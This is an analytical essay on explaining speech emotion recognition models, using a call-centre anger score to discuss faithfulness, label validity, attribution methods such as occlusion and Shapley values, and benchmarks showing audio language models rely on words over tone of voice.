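Two of the four questions, accuracy and faithfulness, can be checked without knowing which emotion the label stands for. If the label were renamed so that the screen read "class 3, because the voice is loud and high-pitched", the supervisor could still check accuracy by comparing the recording's loudness and pitch with the same worker's other calls on the same equipment. An engineer could still check faithfulness by lowering the loudness and seeing whether "class 3" became less likely, which only requires comparing the software's outputs with each other.

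Whether loudness is evidence for class 3 is a different question from whether class 3 is the right answer. Answering either question requires knowing what class 3 refers to and for whom.

A cue supports a target if it is more common when the target is present than when it is absent. As an invented example, suppose customers hear anger in 10% of workers' sentences, and 60% of those sentences are loud, compared with 20% of the others. A loud voice then triples the odds that customers hear anger, from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. But suppose also that workers are equally likely to be loud whether or not they report feeling angry. Loudness then leaves the odds of felt anger unchanged, so it is evidence that customers hear anger but not that the worker feels it.

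Judging support one cue at a time can also be misleading. Suppose anger raises a speaker's pitch above its usual level. One worker's usual pitch is 180 hertz, another's is 220, and both are now speaking at 210. The first worker's pitch has risen by 30 hertz and the second's has fallen by 10, so good software would have to use each worker's usual pitch. A faithful list of reasons for labelling the first worker angry would include "usual pitch is low", even though low-voiced people are no angrier than anyone else.

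In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues call an input of this kind a suppressor. It has no statistical link with the target, but it helps a model remove irrelevant variation from another input that has one. Many popular explanation methods, including Shapley values and LIME, assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that people who learn that an input is important often assume it is associated with the target. A supervisor who saw "usual pitch is low" or "speaker is male" among the reasons could wrongly conclude that such workers are angrier, or that the software rates them as angrier.

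Haufe and colleagues are right that a faithful list of what influenced a model can include features that are not evidence for its conclusion. But the model isn't at fault for using a suppressor, a feature that is informative only in combination with another. A speaker's usual pitch, for example, is uninformative about emotion by itself but informative together with their current pitch, so we should ask whether the two together support the inference.

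### What can a model learn from listeners' labels?

Developers who train software on listeners' votes adjust it until its answers resemble those votes. If one worker felt angry and another didn't, but listeners would label their sentences the same way, this training does nothing to make the software treat the sentences differently. Its reasons for a label can therefore at best explain why listeners would hear that emotion.

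A good objection to this argument is that a model, like the one Schuhmann and colleagues trained, can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because errors in individual labels cancel out. Perhaps listeners' votes are noisy measurements of what speakers feel, and a model trained on enough of them could recover the feeling.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use height to show when averaging reduces error. Each ruler measurement is slightly off, but as long as the ruler isn't biased, the average of many measurements approaches the person's true height. But on dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their heights, and men exaggerate more, so collecting more profiles would not remove the error.

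A listener's vote can be written in the same way:

vote = what the speaker feels + error shared by listeners + error of this listener

Suppose the worker's anger is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and listeners tend to add 3 because of the worker's accent. Averaging over more listeners removes their individual errors, but the average still settles at 5. Software trained on such ratings could learn to predict a rating of 5 very precisely, with no way to find the true value of 2.

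Listeners seem to share errors, since El-Tawil and colleagues' model, trained on listeners' ratings, predicted observers' arousal ratings far better than it predicted speakers' own. In a different setting, the shared error could be small enough for listeners' labels to be a fair guide to feelings. But to show that the error is small, a developer would need other evidence of what speakers felt, because the labels alone can't reveal an error that all the listeners share.

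### Does the score measure what its name suggests?

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach call such a thing a construct, and distinguish it from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns observations into a measurement. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and using a person's income to represent it is one operationalisation. Income would understate the status of an artist who has great wealth but earns little. Felt anger is also a construct, and the call-centre software's score is at most one way to operationalise it.

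People easily lose sight of the difference once the score has a name. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises "measurement by renaming" in research on text, where researchers call a distance between two documents "novelty" without testing whether it measures novelty. A call centre does the same if it puts predicted votes from strangers in a column headed "anger".

Jacobs and Wallach divide the testing into reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. As an example of an unreliable one, they cite an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A call-centre score that jumped whenever the worker changed headsets would also be unreliable.

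Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to capture. It comes in degrees and needs several kinds of evidence. For the anger score, the most useful would be these:

- Content validity: the company states which understanding of anger it means, and the score covers the relevant parts of it. A score based only on loudness would miss cold anger.
- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other measures of the same anger that researchers have already validated.
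- Discriminant validity: the score doesn't follow other things too closely, such as excitement, a regional accent or the distance to the microphone.
- Predictive validity: the score predicts something that anger should affect but that the software didn't use, such as whether the worker asks for a break.

Convergent evidence can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It counts new arrests as new crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that count arrests, but that wouldn't show that any of them measures crime. Likewise, two voice systems trained on strangers' votes may well agree about what the worker feels even if both are wrong.

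*The Proxy Presumption* suggests subtracting the score of a neutral version of a text from the original's score, to remove influences such as topic. A voice system could similarly subtract the worker's average score on routine sentences, such as order numbers read aloud. This would remove any constant effect of a naturally high voice or a sensitive microphone, but the result would still measure perceived anger rather than felt anger.

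A written explanation of a score can't be better evidence of anger than the score itself. If the score mostly measures excitement, a faithful explanation gives reasons to think the worker is excited, even if it begins with the word "angry".

### Correct about what?

Validity tests can compare the score with other evidence, but they don't determine what would make "the worker is angry" true. There are at least four views on that question, and what the supervisor may conclude depends on which one we accept.

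Some people think there is a fact about whether the worker is angry, whatever anyone believes. Ordinary experience supports this view, since people sometimes deny being angry and later admit they were. Much of the discussion about reliability also depends on it. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that many researchers think algorithms can't yet consistently read human expressions, and "yet" makes sense only if there is a fact about the person's emotion to read.

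Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is. A worker with a tight throat who doesn't feel wronged by anyone might be angry according to one theory but not another. Larsen and colleagues see the lack of an agreed definition as one reason to doubt that emotions have a single ground truth.

But disagreement about a construct doesn't make it impossible to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that researchers can measure even a concept as disputed as fairness if they state which understanding of it they are using. The theories would also agree about many cases, such as a worker who has just been insulted and is trembling and shouting. So it is still reasonable to believe that there is a fact about what someone feels, but that belief doesn't give us a way to find it out on an ordinary call.

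A second view gives authority to the worker's own account. If the question is what the worker feels, the worker seems the natural person to answer it. Giordano and colleagues call the choice of which observation defines success "label authority".

But a person can shout "I'm not angry!" and convince nobody, and a worker may hide anger from an employer. These are good reasons to doubt some reports, but not to prefer the software's answer. A friend who doesn't believe the denial knows the speaker and has seen what happened, whereas the software has only a few seconds of sound and past votes by strangers. The most defensible version of this view treats the worker's report as correct unless there is specific evidence against it from that occasion. The software's label isn't such evidence if nobody has established how accurately the software detects felt anger.

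Others would predict only how listeners perceive a speaker's emotions, rather than what the speaker feels. Wong and colleagues think "how third parties perceive speakers' emotions" describes most of the field's labels better than "speakers' true emotions" does. The great advantage of predicting perception is that researchers can test the predictions by playing the recording to listeners like the ones the company cares about.

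This view goes too far as a claim about what is possible, since both models and listeners can predict speakers' own reports better than chance. It may also have little effect in practice. Wong and colleagues cite a study of patent applications for workplace emotion recognition, many of which treated the output as the truth about a worker's inner state. The view is stronger as a rule about what developers may claim for software trained on listeners' votes. Under that rule, the software would display "customers would probably hear anger". A company that finds this statement useless wants to know whether the speaker felt angry, which requires a different kind of evidence.

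The most sceptical view is that inferring inner states from outward signs is unsound, so no explanation can repair it. Kate Crawford, who wrote *Atlas of AI*, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* that there is no good evidence that facial expressions reveal feelings. In a post that NDTV reproduced, she urged people to reject the "phrenological impulse" to interpret inner states with unverified systems. A phrenologist, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, could have given a faithful account of which bump led to which conclusion, but the conclusion would still have been worthless.

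Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey take a milder position. In passages that Wong and colleagues quote, they ask developers to "think twice" before starting such projects, and say that clear alignment between "conceptual models, data, norms, and aims" is necessary but not sufficient. Software that learned from strangers' votes but reports what workers feel would lack that alignment.

The main weakness of the sceptical case about voices is that much of its evidence concerns faces. For example, the 2019 review that TIME cites found no reliable correlation between facial expression and genuine emotion. The voice is a different signal, and everyday recordings do contain some information about what speakers say they feel.

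Still, the sceptics' objection to the call centre holds even if the voice carries some information about emotion. The call centre wants to judge one worker on one call, and a weak average link between voice and emotion can't justify that. The sceptics are too sweeping about the voice in general, but they are right that an explanation can't turn weak evidence into strong evidence. But a faithful explanation can expose a bad inference, which gives critics something specific to object to.

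### Faithful reports of a stereotype

Actors and listeners may share a stereotype of how an angry voice sounds, and software can learn that stereotype from either group's labels. The explanation "because the voice is loud and high-pitched" could then be faithful to the software's reasoning, but the supervisor would learn from it only what people imagine anger sounds like.

Whether the stereotype linking loudness to anger undermines the explanation depends on whether the model is inferring what customers hear or what the worker feels. If customers share the stereotype, it is a real cause of what they hear, so loudness is good evidence that they will hear anger. But loudness is evidence that the worker feels angry only to the extent that angry workers really do become louder.

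Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from American healthcare in which the two kinds of target differed. Hospitals used software to find the patients who most needed extra care, and the software ranked patients by their predicted medical costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were much lower than those of white patients with similar needs. In one system, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. If the software had explained a rejection with "because past costs were low", the explanation would have been accurate and faithful, and low past costs are good evidence of low future costs. The reason would have failed only as evidence of the patient's needs, which the hospital wanted to identify.

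The same thing could happen in the call centre. Suppose the listeners who labelled the training data tended to hear irritation in the raised pitch of one region's accent. The software then analyses 1,000 sentences from workers with that accent and 1,000 from their colleagues, all spoken by people who report no anger. It labels 150 of the first group angry and 50 of the second, always because the voice is loud and high-pitched. Each of the 200 explanations could be accurate and faithful, and a supervisor reading them one by one would have no reason to suspect the accent. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare the two groups and check the labels against the workers' own reports.

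If the company wanted the labels to match customers' impressions, and its customers heard the accent in the same way, all 200 labels could be correct. The workers with the accent would still be three times as likely to get a bad mark for calls on which they felt no anger. We can't decide whether it is fair to score them on that impression by checking faithfulness or correctness. A faithful explanation would at least let a worker reply, "My voice always goes up at the end of a sentence." If the software had used the accent but given some other reason, the worker would be arguing about the wrong thing.

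## Can we tell which features of a voice a model used?

If the call-centre software marked the worker as angry because of an accent, the supervisor needs an engineer to find that out, since the sentence on the screen lists only loudness and pitch. The engineer can't read the answer directly from a neural network's internal numbers, because they have no labels. Most of the available tools come from research on images and treat the spectrogram as a picture.

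### Covering up parts of the sound

The simplest tool is occlusion, in which an engineer blanks out a small patch of the spectrogram, reruns the software and notes how far the score for "angry" falls. Suppose the score falls from 0.80 to 0.50 when the patch covers the word "again", but only to 0.78 when it covers "check". Moving the patch across the whole recording produces a saliency map on which "again" stands out.

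The map shows which parts of the recording affected the software's score, but not which features of those parts mattered. "Again" might have mattered because it was loud, high-pitched or drawn out, or because of the word itself. Like other removal tests, occlusion can miss evidence that occurs twice, such as two equally loud words. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by covering 20% to 40% of a recording at once, in about 3,000 random patterns. They then fit a simpler model that estimates how much each tenth of a second contributed to the score.

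### Tracing the score backwards

Relevance propagation works without edited audio. It splits the score for "angry" among the units in the layer below, according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the spectrogram. If one unit's share is 0.4 and three-quarters of its input came from the patch covering the word "again", that patch receives 0.3 from the unit. A newer version, concept relevance propagation, follows only the paths that matter for a chosen concept, such as one emotion.

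The resulting map depends on the rule for splitting, and it doesn't directly show what would happen if the sound changed. Similar doubts apply to gradient methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) tested three gradient methods and occlusion on a system that detects machine faults from sound. They removed one band of frequencies at a time, retrained the system without it and measured how its predictions changed. Occlusion maps matched these changes best, while the gradient methods often missed the bands that mattered. But a retrained system can learn to rely on other bands, so this comparison partly measures which frequencies the task requires, rather than which ones the original system used.

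Maps can also be unstable. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained nine versions of the same speech encoder that differed only in their random starting point. The versions were at least 99% accurate at identifying speakers, their gender or the command they gave. The researchers compared the top fifth of positions on each pair of maps, which would overlap by 20% by chance. For most tasks, even the most consistent method had less than 50% overlap. Agreement was acceptable only when the researchers masked whole words in spoken commands, where one or two words decide the answer.

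Shen and colleagues assume that such similar models use similar evidence. If they don't, the maps should differ. The study didn't test emotion, but emotional cues, like those that identify a speaker, are often spread over a whole utterance, so there is little reason to expect the maps to be more stable when a model labels a voice "angry".

### Dividing credit among cues

When software starts from measured cues, the engineer can give each cue a score instead of drawing a map. The usual method is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the software's anger score, out of 100, depends on two cues as follows:

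- 10 if it knows neither cue
- 30 if it knows only that the voice is loud
- 20 if it knows only that the voice is high
- 60 if it knows both

If we add loudness first, it contributes 20 points and pitch then contributes 30. If we add pitch first, it contributes 10 and loudness then contributes 40. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, so loudness gets 30 and pitch gets 20. Together they account for the full rise from 10 to 60.

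With more cues, the method averages over every possible order. *Sounding Like a Winner?* (2025) applied it to 88 measures of the voice to learn which ones helped a network distinguish interviews after a win from interviews after a loss. People can interpret the scores only if they understand the cues. For one emotion model, *Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that the most important input was "Feature 1191", a number describing fine detail of the spectrum, which a supervisor could not use.

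A deeper problem is that cues such as loudness and pitch tend to rise together. To calculate a Shapley value, the engineer has to decide what score the software would give if it had the pitch but not the loudness, and there are two reasonable ways to fill in the missing loudness. Suppose the software ignores pitch, and scores every loud sentence 50 and every quiet one 10. Half of all sentences are loud, so the average score is 30. Suppose also that loud sentences are always high-pitched and quiet ones never are. The worker's sentence is loud and high-pitched and scores 50, so there are 20 points above the average to explain.

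The engineer could fill in the loudness from randomly chosen sentences, whatever their pitch. Pitch then doesn't help predict the score, so loudness gets all 20 points. If the engineer instead fills in the loudness only from sentences with the same pitch, a high pitch always comes with a loud voice. Whichever cue comes first then gets all 20 points, and on average each gets 10. The second method would produce the explanation "loud and high-pitched", although the software never used pitch.

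*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the random filling as "true to the model" and the matched filling as "true to the data". An engineer who wants to know which features the software used should choose the random filling. But that means running the software on combinations that may never have been in its training data, such as a very loud voice with a very low pitch.

The credit each cue gets from the matched filling also depends on how many cues the engineer counts, a problem that *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises. The eGeMAPS list includes several measures of pitch. If two of them rise and fall exactly with loudness, those two and loudness get 6.7 points each, so pitch gets twice as much credit as loudness even though the answer depended on loudness alone.

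### Does the map match the textbook?

In *Beyond Saliency*, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) tried to identify what a saliency map had highlighted, as well as where. They trained a network on spectrograms of the 7,442 clips in CREMA-D and the 2,800 in TESS. It was 63% accurate on CREMA-D and 99% on TESS, but TESS has only two speakers, both actresses, so the test voices were almost certainly also in the training data.

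The researchers used occlusion and concept relevance propagation to map the relevant parts of each clip, then selected the five most relevant 0.15-second windows. They measured acoustic cues in those windows and compared them with patterns from the expert literature. In that literature, most cues have high values for anger, fear and happiness and low values for sadness and calm.

In CREMA-D clips that the network classified correctly, the windows chosen by relevance propagation fitted the patterns well. Loudness averaged 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness) for anger and 0.19 for sadness, and shimmer averaged 0.59 decibels and 0.09 respectively. In misclassified clips, loudness was nearly the same for anger (0.45) and sadness (0.43), and shimmer was higher for sadness (0.53) than for anger (0.40). Nasr and colleagues take the match on correct clips as evidence that the explanations are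 reliable, and the mismatch on misclassified clips as a sign that a map can expose faulty reasoning.

Some of the match comes from the clips rather than the maps. In a separate check, the chosen windows were 0.43 sones louder than the full clips for anger and 0.03 sones louder for sadness. If both comparisons used the same clips, whole angry clips averaged about 1.6 sones and whole sad clips about 0.16, so almost any choice of windows would have looked much louder for anger than for sadness. The chosen angry windows were 2.55 semitones lower in pitch than the full clips, the opposite of what the expert patterns predict.

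The average pitch for sadness was 3.80 semitones above 27.5 hertz, or about 34 hertz (Nasr and colleagues give 29), which is far below a normal speaking voice. We would get this average and its large spread (10.75 semitones) if eight of every nine measurements found no pitch and counted as zero, while the ninth was about 200 hertz. So the "low pitch" of sadness may mostly reflect silence and unvoiced sounds.

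Even with perfect measurements, agreement with the textbook would show that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful. The comparison also assumes that the textbook is right, although Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell found too little agreement among studies to describe how each emotion sounds. And if a model has learned to rely on the wrong features, a faithful map of them should disagree with the textbook. For example, a network that relied on loudness would tend to misjudge quiet anger and loud sadness, and a faithful map of those mistakes could look just like the one for the misclassified clips.

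Bolaños and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed network by adding coughs to only the "happy" clips in IEMOCAP. The chance that it scored a random happy clip as happier than a random clip of another emotion rose from 76% to 94%. A faithful map of this network should highlight the cough. A map that highlighted a bright, high-pitched vowel instead would pass the textbook test but hide the network's reliance on the cough.

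Such shortcuts also arise by accident. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) discusses research on detecting dementia from speech in which recording conditions alone could predict the diagnosis. Yet researchers still praise explanations for looking right. *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (2025) describes its emotion explanations as "well-aligned with human intuition" and cites an intuitive link between pitch and valence. That intuition is doubtful, because pitch mostly followed arousal in Bänziger and colleagues' recordings.

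Planting a known shortcut is a fairer test of a map, provided the model has learned the shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) checked whether models had done so for five pairs of sounds, such as applause with laughter in the background. Removing the background sound significantly worsened the models' performance for four pairs. The model trained on dog sounds with a ticking clock showed no sign of using the clock, so a map that left out the clock would have been correct.

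### Deleting and restoring sound

Nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a call centre's software has learned, so engineers usually test maps by deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, they remove parts of the recording, starting with those the map marks as most important, and watch the score for "angry", which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. An insertion test starts from a blank recording and restores the parts in the same order. The score should then rise quickly, again if the map is faithful. *Listening with Attention* (2026) uses both tests on speech transcription and treats them as proxy evidence rather than proof.

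One difficulty is that models still classify a blanked-out recording as some kind of sound. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) replaced 1,100 recordings with three kinds of filler and ran them through three general sound classifiers. Two of the classifiers labelled complete blanks as silence, and the third tended towards music. When the filler was each frequency's average level, one classifier's top label was the hum of mains electricity for 857 of the recordings. The classifiers labelled random noise as white noise or static.

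Partly blanked recordings also caused problems. As sound was restored, a classifier's outputs strayed towards other answers instead of moving in a straight line from its answer for the blank recording to its answer for the original. This sideways movement was on average 41% to 77% as large as the total movement, and methods that track a single score can't detect it. So if the score for "angry" falls when the engineer deletes "again", the software may have lost evidence of anger or reacted to a sudden gap unlike anything in its training data. Training with blanked-out sound reduced some of these effects, but mainly for the kind of filler used in training.

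García-Peguinho and colleagues also point out that deletion tests can be circular, because they favour explanations made with the same filler as the test, so they chose not to rank methods this way. Bolaños and colleagues compared a deletion-based ranking with an independent one, using a network that counted kick-drum hits whose timing was known. A Shapley-based method scored best on deletion but worst at highlighting the actual hits.

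For the call centre, slightly lowering the loudness or pitch of the whole sentence would be a more informative test, because the result would still sound like a real recording.

### Models built from named cues

Another approach is to give the model only named inputs. Zhang and Hain (2026), in *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, used separate software to turn each recording into a transcript and short descriptions, such as "Pitch level: very high". A language model chose the emotion from these descriptions without access to the sound. To test a cue, the researchers deleted only its line.

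On CREMA-D, deleting the speech rate changed 48% of the "neutral" predictions to "disgust". All of the affected clips were in the two fastest of five speed levels. This happened because 37% of the neutral clips in the dataset were in the fastest level, compared with 12% of the disgusted ones. The models had learned how these actors perform disgust, which may not help much with phone calls.

A model's overall score can hide its dependence on a single cue. On MELD, a collection of television dialogue, deleting the loudness level changed 7% of "happy" predictions to "neutral", while other predictions changed from "neutral" to "happy". The overall score barely changed. A stable score therefore doesn't show that an individual worker's label would stay the same without that cue.

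The descriptions leave out a lot, though. After training on CREMA-D, one model scored 45.6 out of 100 with the best set of descriptions and 78.7 with the audio. Explanations from the version that used descriptions may be faithful, but that version is much weaker. Deleting a line also has the same weakness as blanking out sound, since every line was always present during training.

Describing cues to a model that also receives the audio avoids the loss of accuracy, but we then learn less about what the model uses. Tsangko and colleagues gave Audio Flamingo 3 recordings from IEMOCAP together with descriptions of six acoustic properties. Correct descriptions raised unweighted average recall from 0.754 with audio alone to 0.776. Recall was 0.760 with descriptions taken from other clips and 0.758 with descriptions that reversed every cue. The model made some use of correct descriptions, but wrong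 ones didn't lower its recall below the audio-only score. Its answers still depended mostly on the audio, and researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out how.

### Looking inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one recognisable thing. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on the speech encoders Whisper and HuBERT, with 6,144 features for each layer. Some features responded to laughter, whispering or sighs, which a supervisor could check by ear.

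Emotion was harder to trace to a few features. For tasks with five possible answers, such as accent or emotion, it took roughly 500 to 3,000 features to capture most of the relevant information. The features also depended partly on chance. When the researchers repeated the training from a different random start, 51% of the features in HuBERT's last layer had a close match in the new set, but only 7% of those in its first layer did. An explanation that listed three features would therefore leave out most of the evidence, and repeating the training might lead to a different list.

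Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, compared recordings in which the same speaker said the same or nearly the same words in different tones. They tested four audio language models on identifying emotion and on telling questions from statements. In 8 of 11 combinations of model and task, they could read the right category from the model's late layers. In 7, the model's answers relied less on the tone in the recording than on the same tone described in text. So an engineer who finds "high pitch" represented inside the call-centre software still has to change that representation and see whether the label changes.

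Zhao and colleagues made such changes in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. To choose units in the language-model part of each system, they counted how often each unit was active for each emotion when the system answered multiple-choice questions correctly. In one of their two best selection methods, they picked units whose activity for an emotion was far from their average. In the other, they picked units with a wide gap in activity between their top two emotions. A unit active 40% of the time for anger and 25% for its next emotion would score 15 points for anger.

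Switching off an emotion's units lowered accuracy on that emotion much more than amplifying them raised it. Accuracy on the other emotions hardly fell, which is essential to the argument that the units are specific to one emotion. When the researchers instead switched off the units in Audio Flamingo 3 that were most often active, accuracy fell by about 35 points whichever emotion they had chosen the units for, which shows only that the model needs those units.

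The selected units also don't contain everything the model uses. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on IEMOCAP fell from 59.5% to about 46% when they were switched off, still far above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. Switching off more units lowered accuracy further but increasingly affected other emotions as well. Units found with one dataset often worked on another, though unevenly, and those for neutral speech transferred worst.

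These results don't show what in the recording activates the units. The clips differed in words as well as tone, so an anger unit might respond to a raised voice, an insult or both. Peng and Nuchged's matched recordings largely remove that ambiguity. In those models, editing a few dozen sparse features was enough to push answers towards a chosen emotion, and some of the most influential features followed acoustic cues of arousal. But the edits pushed answers towards that emotion in general, rather than correcting only the wrong ones. If the call-centre software worked this way, "because the voice sounded excited" might be a more faithful reason than "because the worker sounded angry".

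None of these interventions tests what speakers feel. Zhao and colleagues chose units using clips on which the model agreed with the dataset's label. In IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast, that label is the emotion annotators perceived. The researchers warn against treating their results as proof that emotion inference reveals a person's mental state.

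## Do audio language models judge the voice or the words?

An audio language model receives the worker's words and tone of voice in the same recording, so the label "angry" could come from either. The model might label "I'll check that again for you" as angry because of how the worker said it, or because people who say "again" on a service line are often annoyed. To find out which matters, researchers test models on recordings where the words and the voice don't express the same emotion.

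### Why a model might follow the words

Developers usually build an audio language model by connecting a text model to an audio encoder and training the combination on speech paired with text. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, suggest that the result may inherit a bias toward words. The text model has learned to associate "furious" with anger before it receives any sound, and it can learn to transcribe speech and answer questions about it without using the tone of voice.

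Training on words can even make a model worse at recognising emotion. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes a model that turns sounds into lists of numbers. Adding recordings of single spoken words to its training data raised its keyword-spotting score by 76 points but lowered its emotion score on RAVDESS from 0.35 to 0.21. A little further training on CREMA-D, where actors say the same sentences in different tones, raised the emotion score to 0.51 and lowered the keyword score by about five points. The model could evidently encode both words and tone, but the word recordings did not train it to distinguish tones.

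*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh et al., 2026) tested audio language models on sentences that four speakers recorded in seven styles, such as happy, sad, laughing and whispering. When the models were prompted to describe the tone, Qwen2-Audio's descriptions matched the style 20% of the time, Chroma-4B's 23% and Qwen2.5-Omni's 54%, compared with 14% for guessing. Chroma-4B labeled "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, including laughing. Yet simple classifiers identified the style with 82% to 85% accuracy from numbers inside each model's audio encoder.

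To measure how far the answers followed the words, Koduru and colleagues computed a ratio:

leakage = W / (W + V)

W is the strength of the statistical association between the model's answers and the sentence, and V is the same for the speaking style. For Qwen2-Audio, the ratio W / (W + V) is 0.234 / (0.234 + 0.006) = 0.98, so its answers depended almost entirely on the sentence. Chroma-4B scored 0.84 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.27. The ratio is biased upwards because there are many more sentences than styles. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters, the ratio fell to 0.79 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.32 for Chroma-4B and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2-Audio's answers still seem to depend mostly on the words, but Chroma-4B's no longer do.

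Koduru and colleagues credit Qwen2.5-Omni's better result to its training, which included generating speech as well as text. This is plausible, since its encoder is nearly identical to Qwen2-Audio's, but the two models also connect the encoder to the language model differently. Qwen2.5-Omni did best on whispering (94%) and laughter (85%), and much worse on sadness (30%).

Ordinary benchmarks can hide this reliance on words, because the words often reveal the emotion. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) gives an example from the emotion task in AIR-Bench, a general test of audio language models. A pipeline that transcribed each recording and gave GPT-4 only the transcript scored 59.5%. One audio language model scored 60.0%, and all the others scored lower than the pipeline. So a model could come near the top of this test without using the voice.

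### Emotional voices with neutral words

Chen and colleagues built the LISTEN benchmark to separate the effects of words and voice. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions, and its clips average 3.5 seconds. In the first of its four conditions, an actor says something neutral, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in an emotional voice. In the others, the words and voice agree, the words and voice conflict, or there are no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs. Of the six models tested in 2025, five received audio and one received only text. These are the percentages correct from audio alone, with three baselines:

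| Condition | Best model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Equal guessing | Commonest label | Gemini's answers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 34.9 | 34.9 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| Words and voice agree | 42.4 | 37.6 | 6.7 | 26.5 | 16.9 |
| Words and voice conflict | 38.5 | 36.9 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 22.5 |
| No words | 22.7 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 32.6 | 9.3 |

Equal guessing picks every emotion equally often. The most-common-label baseline always picks the emotion that is most often correct, so its score is high when one emotion dominates. The last column is the score Gemini would get on average if its answers were shuffled among the clips. Suppose a model answers "neutral" for 80% of clips and "angry" for 20%, while 15% of the clips are neutral and 20% are angry. Its shuffled answers would be right 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. A model that beats its shuffled score is responding to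 something in the clips, even if it overuses one label.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on the transcripts of the neutral sentences. The correct answer was always "neutral", so the shuffled baseline would also be 96.6%. The audio questions had different correct answers, so the drop to 34.9% with audio doesn't mean that sound confused the model.

With neutral words, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about twice as high from audio as a baseline that always guesses the most common label, so it made some use of the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni scored nearly as well, at 34.0%, but fell to 19.8% when it also received the transcript, which gave no clue to the emotion. This is good evidence that words can interfere with a model's use of the voice. It doesn't happen with every model, since the transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 41.7%.

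The conflicting clips are sarcastic lines from television shows. From audio alone, no model did better than always guessing the most common label, though Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 42.6% when it also had the transcript. The models did score higher than a random shuffle of their own answers, but they overused "ridicule" and "frustration". Chen and colleagues conclude that models can detect the conflict without identifying the emotion behind it. This condition has only 381 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

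Reliance on words can't directly explain the models' poor scores for wordless sounds. Chen and colleagues think the models fall back on "neutral" when they have no words to interpret. The models may also be bad at recognising emotion in laughs and sighs, or the clips may be too hard. The clips come from IEMOCAP, whose annotators could see the actors and follow the conversation. The main results don't include human listeners, so we can't tell how well people could do from the sound alone.

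*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) later reran LISTEN with a neutral recording for comparison. Adding measured acoustic cues to the prompt raised accuracy in most settings, so the models were probably missing some useful information in the sound.

The 2025 scores are dated because developers have since released newer models. In *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) at the company Besimple AI tested six of them. They had people perform each short script in three emotions that its words could fit. The benchmark has 280 clips, 40 for each of seven emotions, and the models received only the audio. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 44.3%, and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 scored lowest, at 27.9%, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

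The systems answered "neutral" 45% of the time, although only one clip in seven was neutral. They recognised 38% of the angry clips, and their "angry" answers were right 62% of the time. Call-centre software with the same bias would miss most angry voices.

These clips are acted, and every speaker has a General American accent. A single reviewer decided whether each performance conveyed the requested emotion, so we don't know how many other listeners would agree. The benchmark also has no test with the words alone. It shows that these systems often fail to recognise a tone of voice, but not that they follow the words instead.

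### Frustrated words and frustrated voices

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, November 2026) varied the words and the voice separately. The researchers wrote a neutral and a frustrated version of each of 353 requests, such as maths problems, and used a speech generator to produce each version in both a neutral and a frustrated voice. Eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Muse Spark 1.3, had to ignore the content and label the voice as neutral or frustrated.

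When only the voice sounded frustrated, no model answered "frustrated" for more than 3.1% of clips. When only the words expressed frustration, the models gave that answer for 40% to 75% of clips. So a worker who said "I'll check that again for you" in an irritated tone would probably count as neutral, while one who calmly said "This is the third time I've checked this" might count as frustrated.

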